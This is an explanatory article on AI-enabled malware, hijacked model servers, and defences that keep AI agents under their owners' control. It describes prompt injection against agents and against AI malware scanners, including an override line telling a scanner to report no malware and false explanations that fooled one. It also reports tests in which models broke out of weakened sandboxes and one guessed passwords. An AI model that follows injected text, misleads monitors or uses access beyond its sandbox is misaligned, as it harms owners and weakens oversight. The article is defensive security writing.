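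Thieves don't always need a password to use someone else's AI server, because Ollama, the program SANDWORM_MODE's rewriting engine relied on, and LiteLLM, another popular program for running AI services, don't require one by default. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000 Ollama servers open to the public in 130 countries. About half could use tools as well as produce text. The count dates from January 2026, according to F5's *ai capabilities are advancing faster than ai security*, and doesn't show how many of the servers had been hijacked.

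Between March and May, Zenity Labs detected three operators taking over exposed servers. According to Infobae, one of them sent a 140,000-character message to load an attack framework and direct it at a working French auction site. Another loaded a set of 150 attack tools. Symantec's agent was therefore not the first to run on borrowed models, although its designers had automated more of the process.

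Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, dealt with several cases in 2026 in which fraudulent charges to the owners passed $100,000 in a single day. In the largest case, the charges reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. Help Net Security reports that underground shops resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

A rough calculation shows why an attacker might prefer not to pay. If the model reads 20,000 tokens of context at each of 100,000 steps, it reads two billion tokens in total, which would cost between $200 and $50,000 at those underground prices, depending on the model. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that an owner might notice a spike if a thief used two billion tokens a day, but a thief who used fewer could escape attention.

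### Both tool and victim

A hijacked AI system is both a target and a tool, because a stranger uses it without permission and its output directs attacks on other people. Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* distinguishes two groups of victims: the owners of the exposed models, who pay for the computing, and the owners of the servers that the agent attacks.

The first group might notice only a large bill or a slow machine. The attackers' own program carries out the break-ins, so the model's owner may never see them. This also helps hide the attackers, because the AI company sees a genuine customer's account and the operators of an open server see only a request from the internet. As with QUIETVAULT, closing the account would also cut off the customer.

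Unlike prompt injection, this kind of takeover need not turn an agent against its owner. An attacker who hijacks the model behind the small firm's agent may have no interest in the firm. They write their requests to the model directly, and meanwhile the agent could go on adding up invoices correctly. The firm has lost control of its computing, but not necessarily of its agent. (An exposed MCP server is more dangerous to its owner, because it may also give the attacker the owner's tools.)

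The Toronto worm brings its own copy of the model and steals only the processor time to run it, so it does not subvert anybody's AI system in this way.

### What would stop each program

| | Toronto worm | Agent captured by Symantec |
|---|---|---|
| What adapts | The plan for each machine, and occasionally the worm's own code | The plan, according to the instructions; nobody has reported seeing it adapt |
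| Where the model runs | On infected machines with a large enough GPU | On exposed servers and stolen accounts |
| Who pays for the computing | The owners of infected machines | The owners of the servers and accounts |
| Who could cut off the model | Only someone who cleans or disconnects those machines | The model's owner or the AI company |
| Evidence | 15 laboratory runs | Captured instructions |

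Patching one flaw would have stopped WannaCry from entering a machine, but the Toronto worm might find another way in. Companies would have to fix more weaknesses, and faster. Dividing a network into sections that can't freely connect to each other would limit which machines any one copy could reach. The worm's pace also gives defenders some time to disconnect infected machines. As with mind viruses, any copy they missed could infect the cleaned machines again.

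The worm's need for a large GPU is also a weakness. Only 5 of the 33 machines in the test network were meant to have one. At the start of an attack, the worm relies on GPUs it has already taken over outside the company. Blocking outgoing connections could therefore leave it without a model until it captured a suitable machine inside, which might never happen if the company has none.

Symantec's agent depends on models that other people control, so simple measures would help. Owners can put a password on a model server, use keys that expire quickly and set spending limits. A commercial model might also refuse the instructions despite the jailbreak. The targets would still need ordinary protections such as patches, since a different model could plan the same attacks.

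Cutting off one model might not stop the agent, because it had tools to find leaked keys and more open services. Symantec, quoted by TechRadar, described each compromise as "capable of funding the next". If owners cut off the agent's access after a day on average, it would have to find at least one new model a day to keep running. That doesn't sound difficult with 175,000 open servers, although many may run models too small to plan a break-in.

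## Detecting malware that changes its form

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gives a short proof that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. This limit applies to all scanners, but it doesn't prevent them from catching much real malware. In practice, the harder problem for defenders is distinguishing malware from ordinary software that does the same things.

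### Cohen's argument

As a graduate student, Fred Cohen showed an experimental virus to a security seminar in November 1983. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

Suppose somebody has built a perfect detector, D, which examines any program and always answers either "virus" or "harmless". D is itself a program, so a programmer can put a copy of it inside another program, C. When C runs, it first has D examine C, and then follows one rule:

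C infects other programs if, and only if, D(C) = "harmless"

A program C can be written to run a virus detector D on itself and then do the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies C as harmless, C starts infecting programs, so it is a virus. If D classifies C as a virus, C does nothing, so it is harmless. D is wrong in both cases. A better detector wouldn't help, because someone could write a new C that runs that detector instead.

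Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. If such a checker existed, two programs could each run it on the pair, then act differently if it reported them equivalent and identically if it didn't, so its answer would always be wrong. A person can still prove that the two list-adding programs always give the same total, but because no automatic method works for every pair, a scanner can't always recognise a new version of metamorphic malware from an old one.

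The proof rules out only a detector that always answers and is never wrong. A real scanner can answer "unsure", and some of its mistakes do little harm. For example, if D wrongly calls C a virus, C does nothing, so blocking it does little harm. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, pointed out that every virus can be caught by some detector, although every detector can be evaded by some virus. He suggested accepting some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly argues for methods that work well in practice even if none can work in theory.

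The argument applies equally to malware that never changes, so language models don't affect it, though they may make a particular scanner easier to evade.

### Signatures on parts that stay the same

Cohen's example virus put the number 1234567 at the start of each file it infected, so that it wouldn't infect the same file twice. A scanner could stop this virus by refusing to run any file that began with that number. But the virus's author could defeat the scanner by changing the number to 123456.

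A signature for malware that a language model rewrites has the same weakness, even if the signature matches something as stable as the fixed names in Hortea and colleagues' experiment.

An attacker may be able to evade detection without rewriting the program. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took 50 malicious Windows programs, added to each one a block of data that never runs, and changed some of the descriptive information in the files. Windows Defender had detected 39 of the originals but missed 10 of those after the change. The researchers didn't run the altered programs to check that they still worked, though they had left all the working code alone.

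### Watching what a program does

Behavioural detection examines a program's actions. On Windows, the logging tool Sysmon can record when one program starts another, opens a network connection or looks up an internet address. Security software checks for suspicious combinations of events, such as a program deleting a computer's backups and then overwriting hundreds of documents.

This approach suits malware that changes its form, because rewritten ransomware still has to encrypt files. McBroom gives the example of FunkSec, ransomware that criminals probably wrote with some help from a language model. They produced seven versions in six days in January 2025. The versions shared several behaviors, including turning off Windows Defender and deleting backups. Palo Alto Networks' software raised an alert for every version that ran.

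The same software raised alerts for all 12 of the AI-related samples that McBroom found on customers' computers. But those records end in June 2025, the month Google found PROMPTFLUX, and McBroom doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. Some of the evidence also came from properties of the file rather than its behaviour. The most widespread sample was a fake recipe application, and the two "behavioural" clues that exposed it were an unusual digital signature and file contents that looked almost random. Malware that rewrote itself might change at least the second.

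Legitimate programs often do the same things as malware. In Cohen's example, a compiler that builds a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, although programmers routinely use compilers this way. He proposed raising an alarm when a program performed a normally rare action too often, but an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

A detector that raises too many false alarms is of little use. In *Trident* (2026), researchers gave Gemini reports of what 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs had done, and it wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. Suppose that one program in 1,000 on a company's computers is malicious, and that the detector catches every one. The share of its alarms that are correct is then

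0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.088) ≈ 0.011

or about one in 90. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, half the alarms would be wrong.

*Trident* got around this by having Gemini write detection rules, each describing one kind of behaviour. It then counted how often harmless programs matched each rule. One behaviour that Gemini had flagged as suspicious turned up in 158 of 7,006 harmless programs, or 2.3%, so it was weak evidence on its own. A program that matches many rules is more likely to be malware.

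*Trident* did not specifically test malware written by language models. No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both how often behavioural detection catches such malware and how often it raises false alarms. *LLMalMorph* recorded how many antivirus engines flagged each variant, and *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) tested whether model-written code could run without setting off commercial security products. Such tests measure only misses, so a product that flagged everything would get a perfect score. *MalGEN* (2025) argues more broadly that earlier studies of model-written malware did too little to analyse its behaviour or measure the results.

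### CrowdStrike's work on SANDWORM_MODE

In July 2026, CrowdStrike described its attempt to detect the worm SANDWORM_MODE from how it behaves. The company sells the product it was improving, but its account is unusually frank about what didn't work. Its engineers investigated 14 of the worm's behaviours. Only nine produced a signal, and only two were reliable enough to show to customers as alerts, though CrowdStrike elsewhere says "several". The other signals go only to CrowdStrike's analysts, who look for patterns across many customers.

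The successful detections considered both which program started an action and what the action targeted. Node.js, which runs most npm packages, does many legitimate tasks, so its activity alone reveals little. But an alert can work if it triggers when Node.js accesses a file or runs a command that very few legitimate programs would.

The failures resembled the case of Cohen's compiler, because the worm's actions look like those of legitimate software. To spread, the worm changes projects and publishes packages, which automated build systems may do thousands of times a day. Wiping files looks like secure deletion or routine cleanup, and searching for AI software looks like the checks that programming tools perform on themselves. AI coding assistants also run commands and edit settings files, often through Node.js.

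The worm's delay of two to four days can also outlast the detailed records that security software keeps. The record of the package's installation may be gone by the time the second stage starts, in which case an analyst would see the suspicious activity but not where it came from.

Most of what the worm does would raise no alert. CrowdStrike attributes the small number of alerts more to a lack of clear signals than to a failure of coverage, which may be fair. Two alerts could be enough, since either would reveal the infection, but the first stage steals tokens and cryptocurrency keys as soon as the package runs, so a later alert would come too late to protect them. CrowdStrike shows one alert working against an imitation of the worm, but gives no false-alarm rates and doesn't say how many real infections it caught.

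The company recommends that defenders first learn what is normal in their own organisation, including which MCP servers people install and which programs change an assistant's settings. Nobody has done this for long, because the tools are so new.

### Prompts and keys in the file

Malware that uses a language model usually contains a prompt, and often an API key. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe in *LABScon25 Replay* how their team at the security company SentinelOne searched a year of VirusTotal files for both. Keys from the same provider often share a recognisable format. The team found more than 6,000 different keys in over 7,000 files.

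Most of those files were harmless, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. They contained leaked keys, so a key alone is poor evidence of malware. The team therefore also searched for text that looked like a prompt and used a small language model to judge whether the text had a malicious purpose.

This led them to MalTerminal, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It may be the earliest known malware to use a language model in this way. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack.

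A prompt can be a good signature because the malware has to send it even if the rest of the code changes. But malware like PROMPTFLUX could have the model reword the prompt each time it rewrites the code, as long as the new wording still worked. An attacker could also encrypt the prompt, as virus authors encrypted their code in the 1980s, or have the malware download it later. A search for API keys would miss QUIETVAULT, which uses AI tools that the victim has already logged in to.

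### Programs with no reason to contact a model

A company can also watch which programs contact language models. If a screen recorder on the small firm's computers contacted Gemini every hour, the firm should probably investigate.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) proposes a rule of this kind for finding AI agents that employees have installed without permission. The rule detects a program that looks up the address of a model service and then starts a shell, the part of the operating system that runs typed commands. Recording every lookup as it happens would also catch a program that finishes before the next scheduled scan.

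*Detecting Shadow AI* cites research that used patterns in encrypted traffic to identify which agent had produced it. The method had an F1 score of 0.866, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. It's unclear how well this would work for previously unknown malware.

The rule would cause trouble on a programmer's computer, because coding agents contact a model and then run commands all day. The company could approve certain agents, but malware that sent instructions to one of them would then be hard to notice. PROMPTSTEAL instead posed as an image generator, which many users would expect to contact an AI service.

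Malware could also send its requests through the attackers' own server, so the victim's computer never contacted a known model service. Conversely, Akamai, which sells security services, found malware that hid messages to and from its operators among what looked like ordinary model requests.

### Cutting off the model

When malware uses a hosted model, the company that runs the model sees every request and can refuse to answer. It can do this without access to the infected computers, and disabling one API key stops every copy that relies on that key.

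*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) reports a test of a related defence on experimental ransomware. The researchers hid markers in documents and put a filter between the ransomware and its model. When the ransomware sent the model a marked document, the filter detected the marker and blocked all further requests. The ransomware relied on the model to choose its next steps and write the ransom note, so it stopped before encrypting any files.

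The filter worked in both protected runs, but only after the ransomware had made 6 requests in one and 16 in the other. The method depends on malware sending documents to the model through the filter, so it would not have caught PROMPTSTEAL's requests, which only asked for commands.

Attackers can get around this by replacing their keys, as PROMPTSPY's operators can do remotely. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a China-linked group trying to use a script that automatically opens paid AI accounts and then cancels them. Another China-linked group had tools that combine accounts from several AI companies, so losing one account would matter less. Google suggests AI companies look for the network traffic typical of these tools.

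Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes services that answer anyone without a key, limiting only the number of requests. Google thought the PROMPTSTEAL malware probably used stolen tokens, but Intezer notes that another company's analysis reported none in the file, and suggests that the malware relied on Hugging Face's free service. If Google is right, cancelling the tokens would stop the malware until its operators stole more. If the operators could open free accounts instead, replacing their access would have been easier.

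Open-weight models can remove this point of control. Dongaonkar's *AI Meets Ransomware* reports that PROMPTLOCK uses gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore has no account or key to cancel. If the attacker runs the model on a rented server, the company that owns the server can still shut it down. If the model runs on the victim's machine, only someone with access to that machine can stop it.

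The table compares four ways for malware to reach a model.

| Source of the model | Example | What an AI company can cut off | What defenders can still look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, fixed key | PROMPTFLUX | Every copy that uses the key | The key, the prompt and contact with the service |
| Hosted service, replaceable key | PROMPTSPY | Each key, until the operators send another | The prompt and contact with the service or the operators |
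| The victim's own AI tool | QUIETVAULT | Only the victim's account | The prompt, or an unfamiliar program starting the tool |
| A model on the victim's machine | SANDWORM_MODE's disabled engine | Nothing | The prompt and requests to the local model |

A local model also makes the processor work hard, which might attract attention on an office computer.

### Removing packages from registries

A registry such as npm can delete a malicious package, which stops anyone else from installing it. Automated scanners look for suspicious code in new packages, and Endor Labs' scanner flagged SANDWORM_MODE's packages within minutes.

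Deleting a package doesn't clean the computers that have already installed it, so SANDWORM_MODE's second stage could start on a programmer's computer days after the package was deleted.

Defenders also have to act quickly. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that one criminal group compromised more than 300 software dependencies in a single day. If a worm has infected a popular package, the registry has to remove the bad version without cutting off everyone who needs the good one. It must also cancel the stolen token, or the worm can publish another infected version. Cohen warned of this problem in the 1980s. A virus could keep reinfecting a running system forever unless people removed it faster than it spread or shut down part of the system.

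Marketplaces for agents' skills face a similar problem. In 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace began checking every new skill with Code Insight, a VirusTotal service that uses a language model to analyse code. The marketplace then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. A language model can read a skill's plain-language instructions as well as its code, but attackers can also include text in the skill that is aimed at the scanner's model.

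### Scanners that are themselves language models

FRUITSHELL, one of the five malware families on Google's November 2025 list, contains text meant to mislead such scanners. It is a publicly available program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen it in real operations but did not report whether the text had ever fooled a scanner.

In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished piece of malware called Skynet, unrelated to the "Skynet" mode of Symantec's captured agent. It contained text telling an AI scanner to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the text failed in tests on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, which continued their analysis. Attackers have also hidden prompts in phishing emails to deceive AI scanners,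 according to The Hacker News.

A plausible false explanation can mislead a model far more often than a direct order. Choi and colleagues gave three models information extracted from 50 malicious Windows programs without running them. Before any tampering, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of the programs malicious. Adding a direct order to call the program harmless changed none of those verdicts to "benign", but adding a coherent false explanation of the program's purpose changed 30.

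This differs from ordinary prompt injection because the model still follows its owner's instructions. The model treats the false explanation as evidence, and training it to ignore an attacker's orders may not help it judge whether evidence is true.

Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 called any of the 35 altered programs benign. But GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of them as less than malicious, and Claude did the same for 15, which could lead a busy analyst to put those files aside. However, the researchers had chosen the 35 programs based on Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may have given some of them the same lower rating before the change.

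The false explanation was less effective for malicious Linux programs, whose behaviour it fitted less well. Gemini classified 16 of 40 as benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro rated one as less than malicious and Claude three. The study tested only the models' ratings of the files, and running the programs in a sandbox would still have shown what they did.

Model-based review has similar gaps when it checks code written by other AI agents. In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025), a security reviewer running on GPT-4.1-mini caught all obfuscated malicious code but missed another kind of attack 72% of the time. Code Llama, which had done worse on a simpler attack, resisted this one best of the three models, but the attack still succeeded 48% of the time.

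Choi and colleagues also tried warning Gemini that an attacker might have written any text in the file and that it should verify any claims there about the file itself. With the warning, Gemini classified 15 of 35 malicious Windows programs as benign, down from 29. The researchers recommend having ordinary software check some facts before the model classifies a file. For example, if a file is labeled as coming from a well-known company, the software can check whether the digital signature matches and pass the result to the model.

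## Keeping an AI agent under its owner's control

Four kinds of defence can help keep an agent under its owner's control. Developers can train the model to resist injected instructions and design the agent so that outside text never determines its actions. Owners can limit what the agent can do and prepare to undo the damage if an attack succeeds. Training makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that any particular attack will fail. The other defences depend less on the model's judgement, so they can offer firmer guarantees, though each covers only some kinds of harm.

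### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers teach a model to rank instructions by their source by training it on examples in which text in different roles conflicts, and rewarding it for following the higher-ranking text. According to Li and colleagues, the ranking also matters when low-ranking text asks for something risky, even without a conflict. If a line in an invoice tells the small firm's agent to forward the whole folder, there may be no conflict, because the owner never mentioned forwarding. The model then has to recognise that the request itself is dangerous.

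A stricter rule, such as never doing what a document says, would make agents much less useful. The owner might ask the agent to work through a checklist a colleague emailed, and every item is an instruction inside a tool result. The model has to judge which of these instructions the owner meant it to follow, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

Developers can also mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart more easily. David C notes that even enclosing it in simple tags can help. Marking the text makes injection harder but doesn't prevent it.

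Some of the training now uses automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing. OpenAI uses the attacks this model finds to make its other models more resistant. It built the model partly because its latest models had "saturated" the usual tests, scoring too well for the tests to be very informative.

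A good score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, because many published defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### How often injections still succeed

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports on the model's abilities and risks. One test came from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. Contestants tried to make agents leak data, destroy it or send money in 28 scenarios, and the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

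Newer models seem to be at least as resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it includes. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, which reaches an agent through an email or a web page. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists results that Gray Swan released around the start of December. Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so an owner's choice of model makes a large difference.

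These later figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's without the number of attempts behind them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* rightly described a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

As with ClawWorm, repeated attempts succeed less often in practice than they would if each attempt were independent. The table compares this calculation with four measured results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and cover a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen.

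| Model | Success of one attempt | Attempts allowed | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Some situations are probably much harder to exploit than others, just as there were machines the Toronto worm failed to infect. Anthropic's tests show the same pattern with adaptive attackers, which refined their text in response to what the models did. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning turned on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

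| Agent's work | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the attackers would have broken about 27 of them, but they broke only 13. In the screen test, all of the roughly 15 successes were in one scenario. The average success rate therefore understates the risk to an owner whose agent works in a situation like that one.

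The tests give the attacker an advantage in one respect, because a criminal can rarely practise on the victim's exact setup or make 200 attempts unnoticed. But Anthropic had tuned the coding attacker on older models, so an attacker tuned on Opus 5 might have done better.

The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which check the result of a tool call for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that an attacker can get past this kind of filter by hiding an instruction in a puzzle that a small filter model can't solve but the main model can. A filter as capable as the main model could solve the same puzzles, but it would make every request slower and more expensive.

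In the browsing test, a second classifier also checked the agent's outgoing actions and blocked those that looked dangerous. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* emphasizes that attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios, but that result holds only with both safeguards on. Even then, the true success rate may not be zero. If attackers could break 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no successful attacks about one time in 20.

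A low success rate is less of an obstacle to an attacker who doesn't care which agents are compromised. Anthropic points out that one hostile web page can attack every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read such a page and the attack succeeds 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect to compromise 20 of them.

### A plan made before the email is opened

If an agent is designed so that outside text can't determine its actions, its model doesn't need to resist every injection. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

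Suppose the owner of the small firm asks the agent to pay an invoice that a supplier emailed. An ordinary agent would open the email and then decide what to do, with the supplier's text already in its context. CaMeL finishes its plan before opening the email.

One model, the planner, receives only the owner's request and a list of tools, and writes a short program. In words, it might be:

1. Find this morning's email from the supplier.
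2. Take the invoice number and the amount from it.
3. Look up the supplier's bank account in the firm's own records.
4. Pay that amount to that account.
5. Tell the owner.

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. The planner never receives the email. At the second step, the software gives it to another model, which has no tools and can only fill in the two values the program needs. A hidden instruction in the email might well mislead this model, but the model could only return a wrong number.

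The software also labels each value with its origin and checks a set of rules before it uses a tool. For example, the firm might allow payments only to accounts in its own records and require the owner's approval when an amount over £1,000 comes from an email. The table shows what effect different lines in the email could then have.

| Text in the email | Result |
|---|---|
| The correct amount, £480 | The agent pays it |
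| An order to forward the invoice folder | Nothing, because no step in the plan forwards anything |
| A new bank account for the supplier | Nothing, because the plan takes the account from the firm's records |
| A false amount of £4,800 | The agent asks the owner |
| A false amount of £900 | The agent pays it |

The email can therefore influence the values in the plan but not the steps. CaMeL wouldn't stop ordinary invoice fraud, in which a real supplier overcharges by an amount too small to trigger a check. If the supplier were new, the plan would also have to take the bank account from the email, and the payment's security would depend on the owner checking that account.

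The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence, and typically needed nearly three times as many tokens. These are modest drawbacks in return for a guarantee, but CaMeL guarantees only that the agent will keep to its plan and its rules. Somebody has to write the rules, and a badly written one could permit the payment the owner wanted to stop.

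The design also works much better for tasks whose steps can be planned in advance. A planner can't write out the steps for "do whatever the email asks", because the owner has let the sender choose the actions.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes simpler designs for simpler jobs. In the most restrictive design, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never reads the result, so text from outside cannot reach it. Microsoft's later system FIDES, which PYMNTS also describes, uses information flow control, a method that tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go.

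Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way, because each click normally depends on what appeared after the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which the planner writes out all the likely branches beforehand. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading agents without the defence. A hostile page could still steer the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan by displaying something misleading.

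### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection completely, because language models don't separate instructions from data. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

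OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security writer, also thinks general prevention is impossible, but he acknowledges in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that models are getting better at blocking specific cases.

CaMeL and FIDES accept that an attacker may fool the model. They argue that this needn't matter if software controls what a fooled model can do.

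David C largely agrees about the remedy. He recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on the approach. The main disagreement is about how many useful agents can work under such restrictions. The case for containment is strong for paying invoices, because the steps are known beforehand, but much weaker for a coding agent that has to read a stranger's bug report, work out what it means and decide which files to change. Many owners bought agents because they could make such decisions.

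The history of SQL injection also suggests that a solution may not come quickly. Programmers had known about SQL injection for more than a decade when attacks peaked around 2010. By then, many websites relied on databases, and their builders had done little to protect them. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

### Limits on what the agent can do

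Owners who can't redesign an agent can still restrict it. David C suggests assuming, as a worst case, that a successful injection lets the attacker directly use every tool the agent has. On that assumption, an agent that can read one folder of invoices and prepare payments for approval is far less dangerous than one with the owner's full access to the bank and the disk.

He also recommends that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A supplier has no right to read the firm's other invoices or pay itself from the firm's account, so an agent that has just read a supplier's email shouldn't be able to either. The firm could follow the rule by splitting the work between two agents. One reads emails and fills in a form, and the other, which never sees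 the emails, handles payments from the checked form. Zha and Wang's defence against worms uses much the same principle.

Software has to enforce these limits, because a written rule is only more text that the model may not follow. The short warning against mind viruses worked well, but ClawWorm often got past an explicit ban. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as the previous Opus model did, although most of its other behaviour had improved.

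### Confirmations and approval fatigue

An agent can prepare a hard-to-undo action, such as making a payment, deleting a folder or publishing a package, and then wait for its owner's approval. The approval request should show the actual account, amount or list of files from the tool call rather than relying on the model's summary, because a fooled model could describe a theft as a routine backup.

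Confirmations work only if people read them. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) mentions research linking approval prompts to "approval fatigue", in which people who have seen many harmless requests start to approve them automatically. If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and an attack causes one of those requests every 100 working days, the owner will see 4,999 harmless requests for every hostile one, and reading nearly all of them will have seemed a waste of time.

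More confirmations can therefore make an owner less safe. A better design would let the agent read files and draft documents freely within its limits, and require confirmation only for the few actions that can't be undone. The owner of the small firm might then see two or three confirmations a day, all about money. CaMeL can tire the owner just as much if its rules refer too many decisions to them.

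Software can also make some of these decisions. The classifier in Anthropic's browsing test checks each tool call and blocks those that look dangerous, so the owner needn't approve every step. Together with the probes, it cut the success rate of attacks on the older Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. Anthropic argues that the two checks fail independently, since the probes examine incoming text and the classifier examines outgoing actions. That is plausible for many attacks, but a false explanation that makes an action look legitimate could get past both. The classifier can replace most routine confirmations, but an owner would be unwise to let it approve large payments.

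### Isolation and protected files

A sandbox limits the damage from commands that nobody thought to forbid, and it stopped ClawWorm in every trial. But it offers little protection if a password is stored inside it or is easy to reach from there.

Some models use such openings even without an attacker. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them impossible to complete without leaving it. Claude Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, which is still more than 50 scenarios. An early version of Opus 5 also guessed passwords after being accidentally logged out of a service.

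These tests were designed to tempt the models, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary work. The results still suggest that owners should keep passwords out of the sandbox and have the operating system, not the agent, enforce the boundaries.

The agent's memory and settings files need their own protection. If the account the agent runs under can read these files but not change them, an injected line can't become a standing instruction. The agent could still propose changes for its owner to add by hand, such as a note that totals should be in euros. The owner should also lock the list of tool providers, because the agent would otherwise read the descriptions of false tools, like those SANDWORM_MODE planted, again in every session.

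Locking the obvious files may not be enough. Li and colleagues found that agents also load text from places few owners would think of, including folder names. An attacker could get an agent to create a folder whose name is an instruction, and the agent would read that instruction the next time it started. The companies that make the agents are discussing whether agents should load text from fewer places, which would help more than asking each owner to find every such place.

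### Recovering after an attack

An owner has to detect an attack before recovering from it. David C recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs and every tool call. Failed calls are especially useful, because attackers usually have to refine their text and may cause errors before they succeed. The agent must not be able to edit these logs, or a hidden instruction could make it delete the evidence.

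Backups are the main protection against deletion. They help only if the agent can't delete them too, which rules out a second folder on the same disk and any online storage that the agent's login can erase. A folder that synchronises between computers isn't a backup either, because it copies deletions as well as new files. If the firm made a separate copy every night and had checked that it could restore the copy, it would lose at most a day's work.

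Restoring an agent from a backup doesn't make stolen credentials secret again. If the agent had access to passwords, keys or tokens, the owner should assume that the attacker has them, cancel them and issue new ones. The owner has to do this from a clean machine, because new passwords typed into an infected computer may be stolen too. The owner also needs to act quickly, because a worm can use a stolen token within minutes. Malware can complicate this if it wipes files when it loses its connections. SANDWORM_MODE had a routine that did this, but it was not enabled. The owner can also give the new credentials narrower permissions than the old ones had.

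The owner should then restore the agent's memory and settings as well as start a new session. The restored files should come from a copy that the owner has read and approved, because a recent backup may contain the attacker's line. If the firm keeps nightly backups for a week and the line arrived ten days ago, every backup of those files includes it. The owner can restore invoices from last night's backup but should take standing instructions from the older, approved copy.

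The owner also has to remove the email or document that caused the infection, or at least keep it away from the agent. If several agents share documents or messages, the owner should clean all the agents at the same time so that they can't reinfect one another.

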